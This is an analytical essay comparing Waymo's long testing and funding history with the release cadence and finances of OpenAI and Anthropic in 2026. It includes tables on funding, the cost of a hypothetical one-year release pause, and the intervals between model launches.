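Software is easier to copy than cars. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." Waymo has developed six generations of its driving hardware, partly to reduce the cost of the sensors. It also goes back to testing with a safety driver when it changes vehicles. In July 2026 it was doing this with its newest car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, although it had designed the sixth-generation system to work on more than one vehicle.

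Waymo also has to prepare each new city. Before its planned launch in Munich, it intended to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It also needs charging depots, and it arranged insurance and claims handling for Europe with Allianz Partners. Waymo then opens the service in stages, as it did in San Francisco, and adds freeways last. In Dallas and Houston, it invited the first riders in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone about six months later, in August.

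These steps now go quickly. In early July 2026, Waymo was still preparing to remove safety drivers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. All three cities had commercial service by September 1 (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about five times the size of the Phoenix service area when it reopened in October 2020.

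Physical work is therefore a poor explanation for the first eleven years, because a service covering 50 square miles of suburb didn't need many cars or much mapping. Physical work explains more about the years since, when Waymo has had to build fleets. Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, against about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. A developer with enough computing power can release a new language model to users in all those cities on the same day.

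Karpathy doubts that the job is finished. He told Patel in 2025 that Waymo's cars were not yet economical and that the company had partly moved its human drivers to remote centres where passengers can't see them, though he admitted that he didn't know the details. Waymo says that its remote staff give the cars information about unusual situations, and that an outside audit found that the cars count as autonomous by industry standards. Either way, Waymo also has to provide remote staff as the service grows.

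### Is there a shortcut now?

A company starting today would have better AI, cheaper sensors and better simulation methods. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi argue that it can also do without much of what Waymo built. They are developing end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla uses only cameras, and some of Waymo's rivals consider detailed maps unnecessary. If they are right, a car could learn from data to drive almost anywhere, without lidar or a city map made in advance.

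Waymo published its ten lessons in August 2026 to counter the idea that AI provides such a shortcut. Five concern system design. Waymo recommends combining cameras, lidar and radar, using detailed maps, replacing many small models with a few large ones, checking their decisions with a separate validation layer, and using vision-language models for reasoning but not for control. The other five concern testing and learning: closed-loop simulation, the Critic, a formal process for deciding when a version is ready, a cycle of retraining models on driving data, and driving with no human in the car. Waymo sees no substitute for driving without a human, because a supervising human or a simulator can hide problems that the car would have to handle on its own.

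The two sides are closer on technology than their argument suggests. Dolgov told George that Waymo also uses end-to-end models, and that the choice is not between them and something else. He said that a team with such a model, a vision-language model and a simulator can produce a great demonstration almost immediately, but that this is not enough to remove the driver. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

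Waymo's case is strongest on testing. Better AI may help a newcomer reach 99.999% reliability sooner, but by the rule of three it would still need 300,000 trips without a failure to demonstrate that. A large fleet could complete those trips quickly. Waymo and Tesla disagree partly over whether trips under human supervision should count. Waymo has a point, because when a driver takes over, no one can see what the car would have done next.

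The case for lidar and maps is weaker. Waymo cites its 200 million driverless miles as clear evidence that cameras alone are not enough, but its cars drove those miles with all three kinds of sensor, so the record shows only that the combination works, not how a camera-only car would have done. Thirumalai offered more direct evidence when he told Axios that the perception of Waymo's models was far better in training with all three sensors than with one or more removed. The post gives no figures for this, though, or for the end-to-end systems that Waymo rejected. Better perception with all three sensors also doesn't prove that a car needs them all, and people drive without lidar.

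Waymo's design also did not prevent the freeway failures of 2026. The cars involved had lidar, maps and a validation layer, but that layer can stop a car from entering a closed lane only if some part of the system has recognised the closure. Waymo's approach has therefore not solved the problem of rare events either, though this doesn't make end-to-end systems any safer.

Both sides have money at stake. Waymo has a head start to protect, and Tesla, Wayve and Waabi need investors to believe that they can catch up in less than fifteen years. Tesla has also promised that the many cars it sold without lidar would one day drive themselves. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable and expects the industry to move towards it, but he spent five years building it and had already publicly predicted its success.

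Patel's point about inherited technology gives some reason to expect newcomers to launch a first public service faster than Waymo, which took eleven years. There is much less support for the claim that they can skip slow testing. A driverless camera-only fleet with a crash record as long as Waymo's would be the best evidence on whether cars need lidar.

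## Who paid for the wait, and could an AI company finance one?

A company that tests slowly spends money for years before it earns any. Waymo raised no money from outside investors until 2020, so Google, and later Alphabet, paid for the first eleven years alone.

### What Waymo spent and what it raised

Google did not publish the cost of its car project, but one figure came out by accident in 2017, when Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets. A Waymo financial analyst gave sworn testimony, and whoever redacted the dollar amounts in the transcript missed one in a question from Uber's lawyer. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* put the project's cost at $1.1 billion from 2009 to the end of 2015. Waymo wanted damages based on its development costs, so it had a reason to count them generously. Even so, FreightWaves' *Google has spent over $1.1 billion on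 driverless vehicle technology* pointed out that Google's operating profit at the time would have covered all seven years in less than a month.

Most of the later public figures are for money raised, which Waymo may not have spent yet.

| Date | Type | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2015 | Spent | $1.1 billion | Google |
| 2020 and 2021 | Raised in two rounds | $5 billion to $6 billion in total | Alphabet and outside investors |
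| October 2024 | Raised | $5.6 billion | Alphabet and outside investors |
| February 2026 | Raised | $16 billion | Alphabet (reportedly $13 billion) and outside investors |
| October 2026 | Borrowed | $5 billion | Pimco, Blackstone, Sixth Street and other lenders |

Waymo raised an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion in 2020 and 2021. This is what remains after subtracting the 2024 and 2026 rounds from the total of about $27 billion that EVMagz reported after the February 2026 round.

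Alphabet led the 2024 round, according to Teslarati's *Waymo closes on latest funding round of $5.6 billion*. Three outside investment firms, Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, led the 2026 round. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) gives a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money, and calls Alphabet the majority investor, but does not say how much Alphabet paid. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) gives Alphabet's planned share as $13 billion. If that is right, Alphabet supplied about 80% of the $16 billion, even though outside firms led the round.

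Waymo borrowed money for the first time in October 2026. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that it first sought a little over $3 billion but borrowed $5 billion, at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year. Waymo must now pay lenders whether or not its service grows, an obligation the Google project never had. It still suspended freeway rides in every market a month later.

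In early December Waymo was discussing a sale of about $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of around $140 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026). The talks were at an early stage. Waymo has not announced plans to go public, though Fortune (2026) noted recurring speculation that Alphabet would eventually spin it off.

### Losses under "Other Bets"

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss. It reports Waymo together with several smaller businesses, including an internet provider, as "Other Bets". The division lost $813 million in the second quarter of 2023 and $1.1 billion a year later, according to techyes.pages.dev (2024). Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports losses of $1.43 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

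Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in that last quarter, after subtracting the loss from Other Bets. At that rate, it earns $2.05 billion in less than five days. The reporting arrangement probably helped Waymo too, because a shareholder who wanted Alphabet to close its car business in 2017 could not tell from the accounts how much that would save. A rich parent company was not enough, since Cruise had General Motors behind it and still failed.

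The early years cost much less than the later ones. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015, an average of about $160 million a year. Other Bets now loses that much in about seven weeks. Some of that loss comes from businesses other than Waymo, but much of the increase probably comes from Waymo's spending on cars, depots and staff in new cities. Waymo's costs from 2016 to 2020, when it was running its Phoenix pilot, are unknown outside Alphabet, and so is the total cost of reaching the first public driverless ride.

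Waymo also gave up very little revenue by waiting. At an assumed $20 each, its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in early 2020 would have brought in $1 million to $2 million a year. Even now, Waymo's revenue can't be more than about $1.5 billion a year, because Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

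OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue than Waymo and have promised to spend far more. In the table, cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recent quarterly revenue | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $11.6 billion (second quarter of 2026) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash flow | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | Gained about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
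| Computing | Plans to spend $856 billion | Contracts worth $630 billion, of which it cannot cancel $441 billion |
| New capital | Trying to raise $20 billion | Raised $65 billion in May and at least $81 billion in November |

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $21 billion loss is the difference between 2025 revenue and spending of $34 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used leaked audited accounts to put the loss at about $38.5 billion. The additional $17.5 billion must come from items outside ordinary spending, probably accounting changes that used no cash.

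Cash burn is a better measure of whether a company can afford to wait. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the expected burn for 2026 about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. At the new rate, OpenAI would burn as much cash in nine days as Google spent on its first seven years of self-driving work.

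OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to burn another $40 billion, mainly because of computing costs (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In February 2026 the company told investors that its computing bill would be around $600 billion. By July it had raised that figure to $856 billion and was projecting a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Investors and lenders have to cover that burn, but OpenAI has given investors more time to join its unfinished $20 billion round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

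Anthropic has stronger finances. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the financial disclosure a company must make before selling shares to the US public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its official loss for the latter period was $80 billion, but nearly all of that reflected a change in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Without that and other non-cash items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Computing cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter, a little under half its revenue, whereas two quarters earlier computing costs had exceeded revenue.

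Most of Anthropic's computing bill is still to come. The company must pay at least 70% of the $630 billion in its seven main contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, puts its commitments at about $800 billion, perhaps because that figure includes other kinds of obligation.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Both companies needed investors just as AI shares were falling. On November 5, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the main index of chip companies fell about 12.3%, according to 凤凰网's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026). One of the main triggers was fear that the newly elected Congress and local governments would restrict data centres. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi cut their estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 from almost 90% before the election to below 60%.

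Anthropic went ahead with its IPO at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Tully had reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina's later figure is more than $100 billion, which may include shares sold afterwards.

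Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Most of that gain disappeared the next day. *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street* (Lang and Goldfarb, 2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value that week. By December 2, Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than at the offer price.

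Investors were therefore still willing to put a record sum into an AI company, but not into every one. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking. Waymo, by contrast, had only one investor to convince during its first eleven years.

### What a one-year pause would cost

Suppose a lab with OpenAI's finances releases no new model in 2027. Its costs depend on a few assumptions:

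- The lab starts the year with revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter rate of $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year.
- Without a pause, it would meet OpenAI's forecasts for 2027: revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion. Its planned spending is therefore $145 billion.
- It continues to sell its existing models and to develop new ones internally.
- It cannot reduce its spending, because it has already committed to the computing.
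- It receives payment as it earns revenue, and it pays nothing extra to borrow.

Cash burn is then $145 billion minus whatever revenue the lab still earns. The last line of the table allows spending to vary.

| What happens during the pause | Revenue | Spending | Cash burn | Extra burn caused by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion | None |
| Half the expected growth still happens | $72.5 billion | $145 billion | $72.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
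| Revenue stays flat | $40 billion | $145 billion | $105 billion | $65 billion |
| Half the revenue disappears steadily over the year | $30 billion | $145 billion | $115 billion | $75 billion |
| Revenue stays flat and the lab cuts spending by 30% | $40 billion | $101.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $21.5 billion |

Most of the cost is lost growth. If revenue stays flat, the pause costs $65 billion. Losing half the customers as well adds only $10 billion in the first year, though the lab would enter 2028 with half its former revenue.

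Recent history gives some support to the case in which revenue stays flat. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, while OpenAI was on its way to $13 billion for the year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was higher than OpenAI's in the third. New spending on AI can evidently shift from one developer to another within about a year. OpenAI's revenue still nearly tripled over the same period, so a lab can fall behind a rival without losing its existing sales. But both companies kept releasing new models, so their revenues don't show what happens to a company that stops.

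The $105 billion revenue forecast could also be far too high. If revenue would have reached only $70 billion without a pause, a pause with flat revenue would cost $30 billion instead of $65 billion. But the lab would still have to find $105 billion in cash, because neither its spending nor its actual revenue would change.

The assumption about spending matters most. A lab that stopped releasing models might also train fewer of them, hire fewer people and rent out spare computing capacity. The 30% cut in the table is only an illustration, though it matches the share of Anthropic's contracts that it can cancel. Renting out capacity may not bring in much, since The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates in early December.

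### Who could pay for it?

OpenAI could not finance this pause from its own business. With flat revenue and fixed spending, it would need $105 billion in one year, more than five times what it is struggling to raise now. Even with the 30% cut, it would need three times the current round. It would also have to ask investors for the money after giving up the growth it had promised them.

Anthropic could probably finance a one-year pause. Its initial public offering raised its reserves of cash and short-term investments from $122 billion to roughly $200 billion. If it had to pay the $441 billion in equal amounts over five years, it would owe about $88 billion a year. With revenue staying at the second-quarter rate of about $46 billion a year, it would be $42 billion short before paying staff and other costs. Its reserves could cover that, and could cover the full $88 billion even if it earned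 nothing. The real payments may start lower and rise later, which would make an early pause easier to afford and a long one harder.

Anthropic would mostly lose future growth. After the year, it would still owe about $353 billion on those contracts, which it signed expecting far higher revenue. Its shareholders paid about 32 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. A pause that the company could easily survive might therefore still cost its shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars.

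A new lab with few customers and no computing contracts could wait more cheaply, as Google's car project did. But it would need to stay small, which would make it hard to build a frontier model. Google's early self-driving team needed only engineers and some cars, and the first large bills came when Waymo put fleets on the road, after it had a working product. An AI developer has to pay for much of its computing before it knows how good the model will be.

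Google is the developer best able to subsidise a wait. An extra $65 billion is less than five months of Alphabet's operating profit, and Alphabet does not need a new funding round to pay its staff. But its spare cash is less than its operating profit. Hong reports that it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating profit and over twice what it spent a year earlier.

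Alphabet also has more to lose from waiting on AI than it had with cars. The wait for robotaxis didn't drive people away from Google Search, but a year without new AI models could send some of Alphabet's customers elsewhere. Its cloud business, which sells computing and AI to other companies, more than doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and search and its other consumer services bring in another $96.3 billion. On October 29, a sell-off that analysts blamed on the search business cut Alphabet's market value by $482 billion, nearly four times Waymo's valuation. Alphabet can afford to wait on AI, but its shareholders would notice the cost much sooner than they noticed Waymo's.

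## How often are frontier models released, and is that the right number to compare?

A lab that paused for all of 2026 would have skipped five or six new versions of its best model. OpenAI launched five by late November and Anthropic launched six, so each company averaged about one every two months. Published figures for the time between releases that year range from four days to more than two months, depending on which models and labs are counted.

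### Two labs' best models

The table lists each general-purpose model that OpenAI or Anthropic launched as its new or upgraded flagship. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and variants that differ only in thinking longer. Each interval is the number of days since the same company's previous entry.

| OpenAI | Date | Interval | Anthropic | Date | Interval |
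|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | | Claude 1 | Mar 14, 2023 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 6, 2023 | 237 | Claude 2 | Jul 11, 2023 | 119 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 189 | Claude 2.1 | Nov 21, 2023 | 133 |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | 122 | Claude 3 Opus | Mar 4, 2024 | 104 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | 168 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20, 2024 | 108 |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | 48 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Oct 22, 2024 | 124 |
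| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | 113 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | 125 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 84 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 |
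| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 84 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 69 |

Anthropic's *Release notes* give its launch dates from August 2025 to September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the last launch date. The dates of the two newest OpenAI models come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Most of the others come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The dates for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are their developers' announcement dates, which are earlier than Epoch's for GPT-4 Turbo and later for Claude 3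 Opus.

Even this short list requires judgement about which models to include. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model in early 2025, but o1 already scored higher on Epoch's index of general capability. Leaving out GPT-4.5 would raise OpenAI's average interval for 2025 from 91 days to 114.

Decisions not to release also affect the intervals. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. That launch would have split the last 75 days into two intervals of about five weeks each. OpenAI released two lesser models in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *ملاحظات الإصدار*, the Arabic edition of OpenAI's release notes, gives October 26 as Terra's release date.

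### Why other counts are so much shorter

The most dramatic figures combine several labs. In the newsletter essay *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship models from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between one release and the next from any of these labs was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If seven labs together release a model every 8 days, each releases one about every 56 days on average, which is close to the two-month intervals in the table. Three of the labs (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) only started in 2023, so new companies account for part of the fall from 38 days to 8. Segreto makes the same point and notes that adding four more labs would shrink the gaps further.

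Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, covers 223 models from ten labs and divides the days in each year by the number of releases. It counts 63 models from OpenAI, compared with 14 in the table above.

Segreto also gives averages for single labs, and for 2026 these are about half as long as the table's. Anthropic's 29-day average can be reproduced from its release notes. The company launched six models between February 5 and June 30, 2026, including two from its mid-sized Sonnet line, which makes five gaps over 145 days. This leaves out the 73 days between Anthropic's last model of 2025 and its first of 2026, and including them raises the average to 36 days. The 55-day average for 2025 can be reproduced only if Haiku 4.5, a small model, counts as a flagship.

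| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagships in the table above | 237 | 156 | 91 | 68 |
| Anthropic, flagships in the table above | 126 | 112 | 80 | 58 |
| OpenAI, Segreto | | 103 | 52 | 35 (to July) |
| Anthropic, Segreto | | 116 | 55 | 29 (to July) |
| Seven labs combined, Segreto | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to July) |
| Ten labs combined, Keenable | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |

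The intervals in every row fall from year to year, so releases have accelerated since 2023. Whether the acceleration continued through the second half of 2026 depends on which models are counted. Anthropic launched six more models of all sizes between July 1 and November 9, or one every 22 days, a faster pace than before. But the average interval between its flagships rose from 49 days in the first half of the year to 77 in the second.

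Extrapolating the release pace is risky. Segreto extends the trend to a new frontier model every day by about 2029 or 2030 for the industry, 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI, but doubts it will last. Labs can switch only once from saving their improvements for an annual flagship to shipping smaller improvements more often, and they have already done so.

The investment firm ARK calculated the median interval between releases for OpenAI alone and found that it fell from 170.5 days to 49. The table's median for OpenAI in 2026 is 75 days. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, would make the first three intervals of the year 56, 28 and 49 days, with a median of 49. ARK may have counted this coding model, which would explain most of the difference.

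SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes minor updates. As of June 2026, by its count, Anthropic was releasing six major models a year and OpenAI five, or one every 61 and 73 days, nearly the same as in the table. It concluded that only these two labs were accelerating. Google's pace had been steady until a burst of releases that spring, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had released nothing at the frontier since Llama 4 in April 2025.

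The conclusion about Meta was wrong, or at least relied on a very narrow definition of the frontier. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 152.6, far above Llama 4's best model at 133.0 and less than four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta had released two more versions by August 5. In July, Segreto repeated the claim about Meta. DeepSeek fits the SwiftAlerts account better, since it released the main versions of its largest model in December 2025, April 2026 and August 2026.

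### What counts as the release date?

All these counts rely on each model having a single release date. Anthropic initially let only a few organisations use its Mythos model because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some people outside the company could therefore use a Mythos model weeks before the table's release date for Fable 5. Waymo's launch date is similarly ambiguous, since selected riders took driverless trips about a year before the public could.

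OpenAI also released its recent flagship models in stages. It previewed GPT-5.6 Sol before the July 9 launch, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to selected customers before it was broadly available. Most users therefore got access to GPT-6 Astra after its September 3 release date.

Launch counts also leave out withdrawals. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it, and restored it on July 1. A customer who missed those three days would have first had access 62 days before the next version, instead of 84.

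### More releases, smaller steps

Shorter gaps between releases don't by themselves mean faster progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year before then. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

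Both labs shortened their release intervals during the period of steady 14-point growth, so the average gain per release must have shrunk. OpenAI's flagships gained 21 points over four releases from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or about 5 points each. They gained 11 points over the next five releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 2 points each. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5.

This matters for the comparison with Waymo because a developer that released half as often might reach the same capability by the end of the year, in fewer, larger steps. Slower releases would then delay each improvement by a few weeks without slowing the underlying research. The main weakness of this argument is that nobody knows whether two points at the top of Epoch's index matter as much as two points lower down, and a small gain might be enough to make a model useful for a new job.

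SwiftAlerts was testing a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that labs whose AI helps build the next AI should ship faster and faster. Anthropic's engineers, for example, use its coding tool to write training infrastructure, and OpenAI uses Codex to develop Codex. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. If AI were already accelerating the research itself, Epoch's trend line would probably bend upwards, but it stayed steady through June 2026.

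Pace can also be measured by how long the best model keeps its lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, o1's, at a little over three months. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the lead every 53 days on average. The length of a developer's lead over its rivals therefore shrank more than the time between its own releases.

### Lead time against lead time

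Comparing Waymo's fifteen years of development with a two-month interval between model releases makes Waymo look about ninety times slower. The gap is much smaller when the comparison uses lead time for both.

| Starting point | Waymo, to public driverless rides in October 2020 | OpenAI, to ChatGPT in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project or company | 11 years 9 months (January 2009) | 6 years 11 months (December 2015) |
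| First working version | About 10 years (ten test routes, 2010) | 4 years 5 months (GPT-1, June 2018) |
| First success of the basic approach | 15 years (second desert race, October 2005) | 5 years 5 months (transformers, June 2017) |

By these measures Waymo took between 1.7 and 2.8 times as long. None of the starting points is perfect. OpenAI didn't set out in 2015 to build a chatbot, whereas Google's team wanted a self-driving car from the beginning. GPT-1 was also a much rougher prototype than the 2010 car, which had already driven a thousand miles of chosen roads. GPT-1 could continue a piece of text and, after extra training, answer certain kinds of question, but nobody could have used it as an assistant.

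The end points also differ. OpenAI let selected developers use GPT-3 from June 2020, two years after GPT-1. The closest equivalent at Waymo is the Phoenix pilot of April 2017, seven years after the test routes, when selected riders still had a safety driver. Waymo therefore took about three and a half times as long to reach its first selected users. ChatGPT's public launch also covered much of the world at once, while Waymo's covered about 50 square miles of suburb.

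Still, ordinary causes could explain a difference of two to four times. Waymo needed several more nines of reliability, and it did its early work before the advances in AI that OpenAI started with.

### Version against version

The time between frontier model releases should be compared with the time between Waymo's software updates. Waymo publicises new cities and hardware but rarely individual versions of its driving software, so outsiders see only some of the updates. In about a year, Waymo released corrections for school buses, construction zones and police-directed intersections, but these three addressed faults that had attracted a regulator's attention, and it probably made many other updates.

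The construction-zone update took 13 days to reach all the affected cars. At that speed, Waymo could hardly have updated those cars every day, but it could have done so every few weeks. The most important number missing from the comparison is how often it actually does. If Waymo updates its cars every month or two, it releases new versions about as often as OpenAI, and the two companies differ in how they test a version and how far each version is allowed to go.

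OpenAI also changes its models between major launches. Its *Model Release Notes* list ten new models or changes to existing ones between January 10 and March 18, 2026, roughly one a week. Only GPT-5.4 is in the table. The others included small models, a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant and several changes to how long a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI made one of the changes to thinking time by accident in January and reversed it on February 4.

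Such changes can still go wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in potentially harmful content. This iterative deployment over days resembles Waymo's corrections more closely than the launch of GPT-6 does.

Waymo's hardware changes much less often, with six generations in nearly eighteen years, or about one every three years. The nearest equivalent for a language model may be a new whole-number generation. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after that. The gaps between Anthropic's generations grew instead, from 4 months between Claude 1 and Claude 2 to more than 12 months between Claude 4 and Claude 5. Version numbers are partly marketing, so neither trend deserves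 much weight. But a developer can appear to be speeding up or slowing down depending on whether one counts whole-number versions or the decimal versions between them.

Waymo has also sped up its city openings. The first two were 44 months apart, and it later opened four in a single month. Both industries took years to produce the first public version and then expanded much faster.

### Methods, applications and adoption

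In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to keep these measures apart. They divide technological progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread that follows. They expect methods to improve quickly, while applications and adoption take much longer, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

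Electricity is one of their precedents. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put the motors into buildings designed around steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners had changed the factory layout and the way people worked.

In these terms, the transformer is a method and Waymo's robotaxi is an application that uses it. A customer who books a ride instead of driving has adopted the application. A new GPT or Claude is mainly an improvement in methods, though it is also a finished product when used in a chatbot. Waymo's fifteen years should therefore be compared with the time it would take to build a dependable AI doctor or accountant on top of a language model. Developers have had only about four years to try this since ChatGPT was released.

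The stages can also overlap, as they did at Waymo, so some of its fifteen years were spent on invention. The distinction is a reason to expect a slow rollout of an AI accountant, but not a fifteen-year one.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

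They add that AI shows a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones, which suggests that applications will mature at very different speeds. A programmer can often test new code in seconds, so a coding product might keep up with model releases. Driving is also verifiable, but the rarest failures appear only after millions of miles. A company's strategy or a patient's long-term treatment may be harder to check than either, because the outcome comes late and has many causes.

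### One model, many uses on the first day

A general-purpose model can skip some of these stages. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its product for office work, its coding tool and the interface that other companies build on, all on the same day. A company whose legal or medical product already uses an OpenAI model can switch to a new model with a small code change. Individual users may not have to decide anything. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

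Waymo can also send new software to every city it serves. But it can't start service in a new city with software alone, because it needs maps, depots, cars and often permits there. A language model's user can try it on a new kind of work just by typing a request. Invention, application and adoption can all happen on the day of release for a person who wants help with a letter or a computer program.

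A business may have access to a model on release day long before it depends on the model. Businesses often control which models their staff can use. Anthropic added a setting for this in July 2026, and OpenAI's enterprise customers have similar controls. When OpenAI removed old models from ChatGPT in early 2026, it left them available to outside developers, so a company could keep a version it had already tested. A hospital may therefore have access to a new model for months before letting it affect patient care. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but only if the hospital actually waits.

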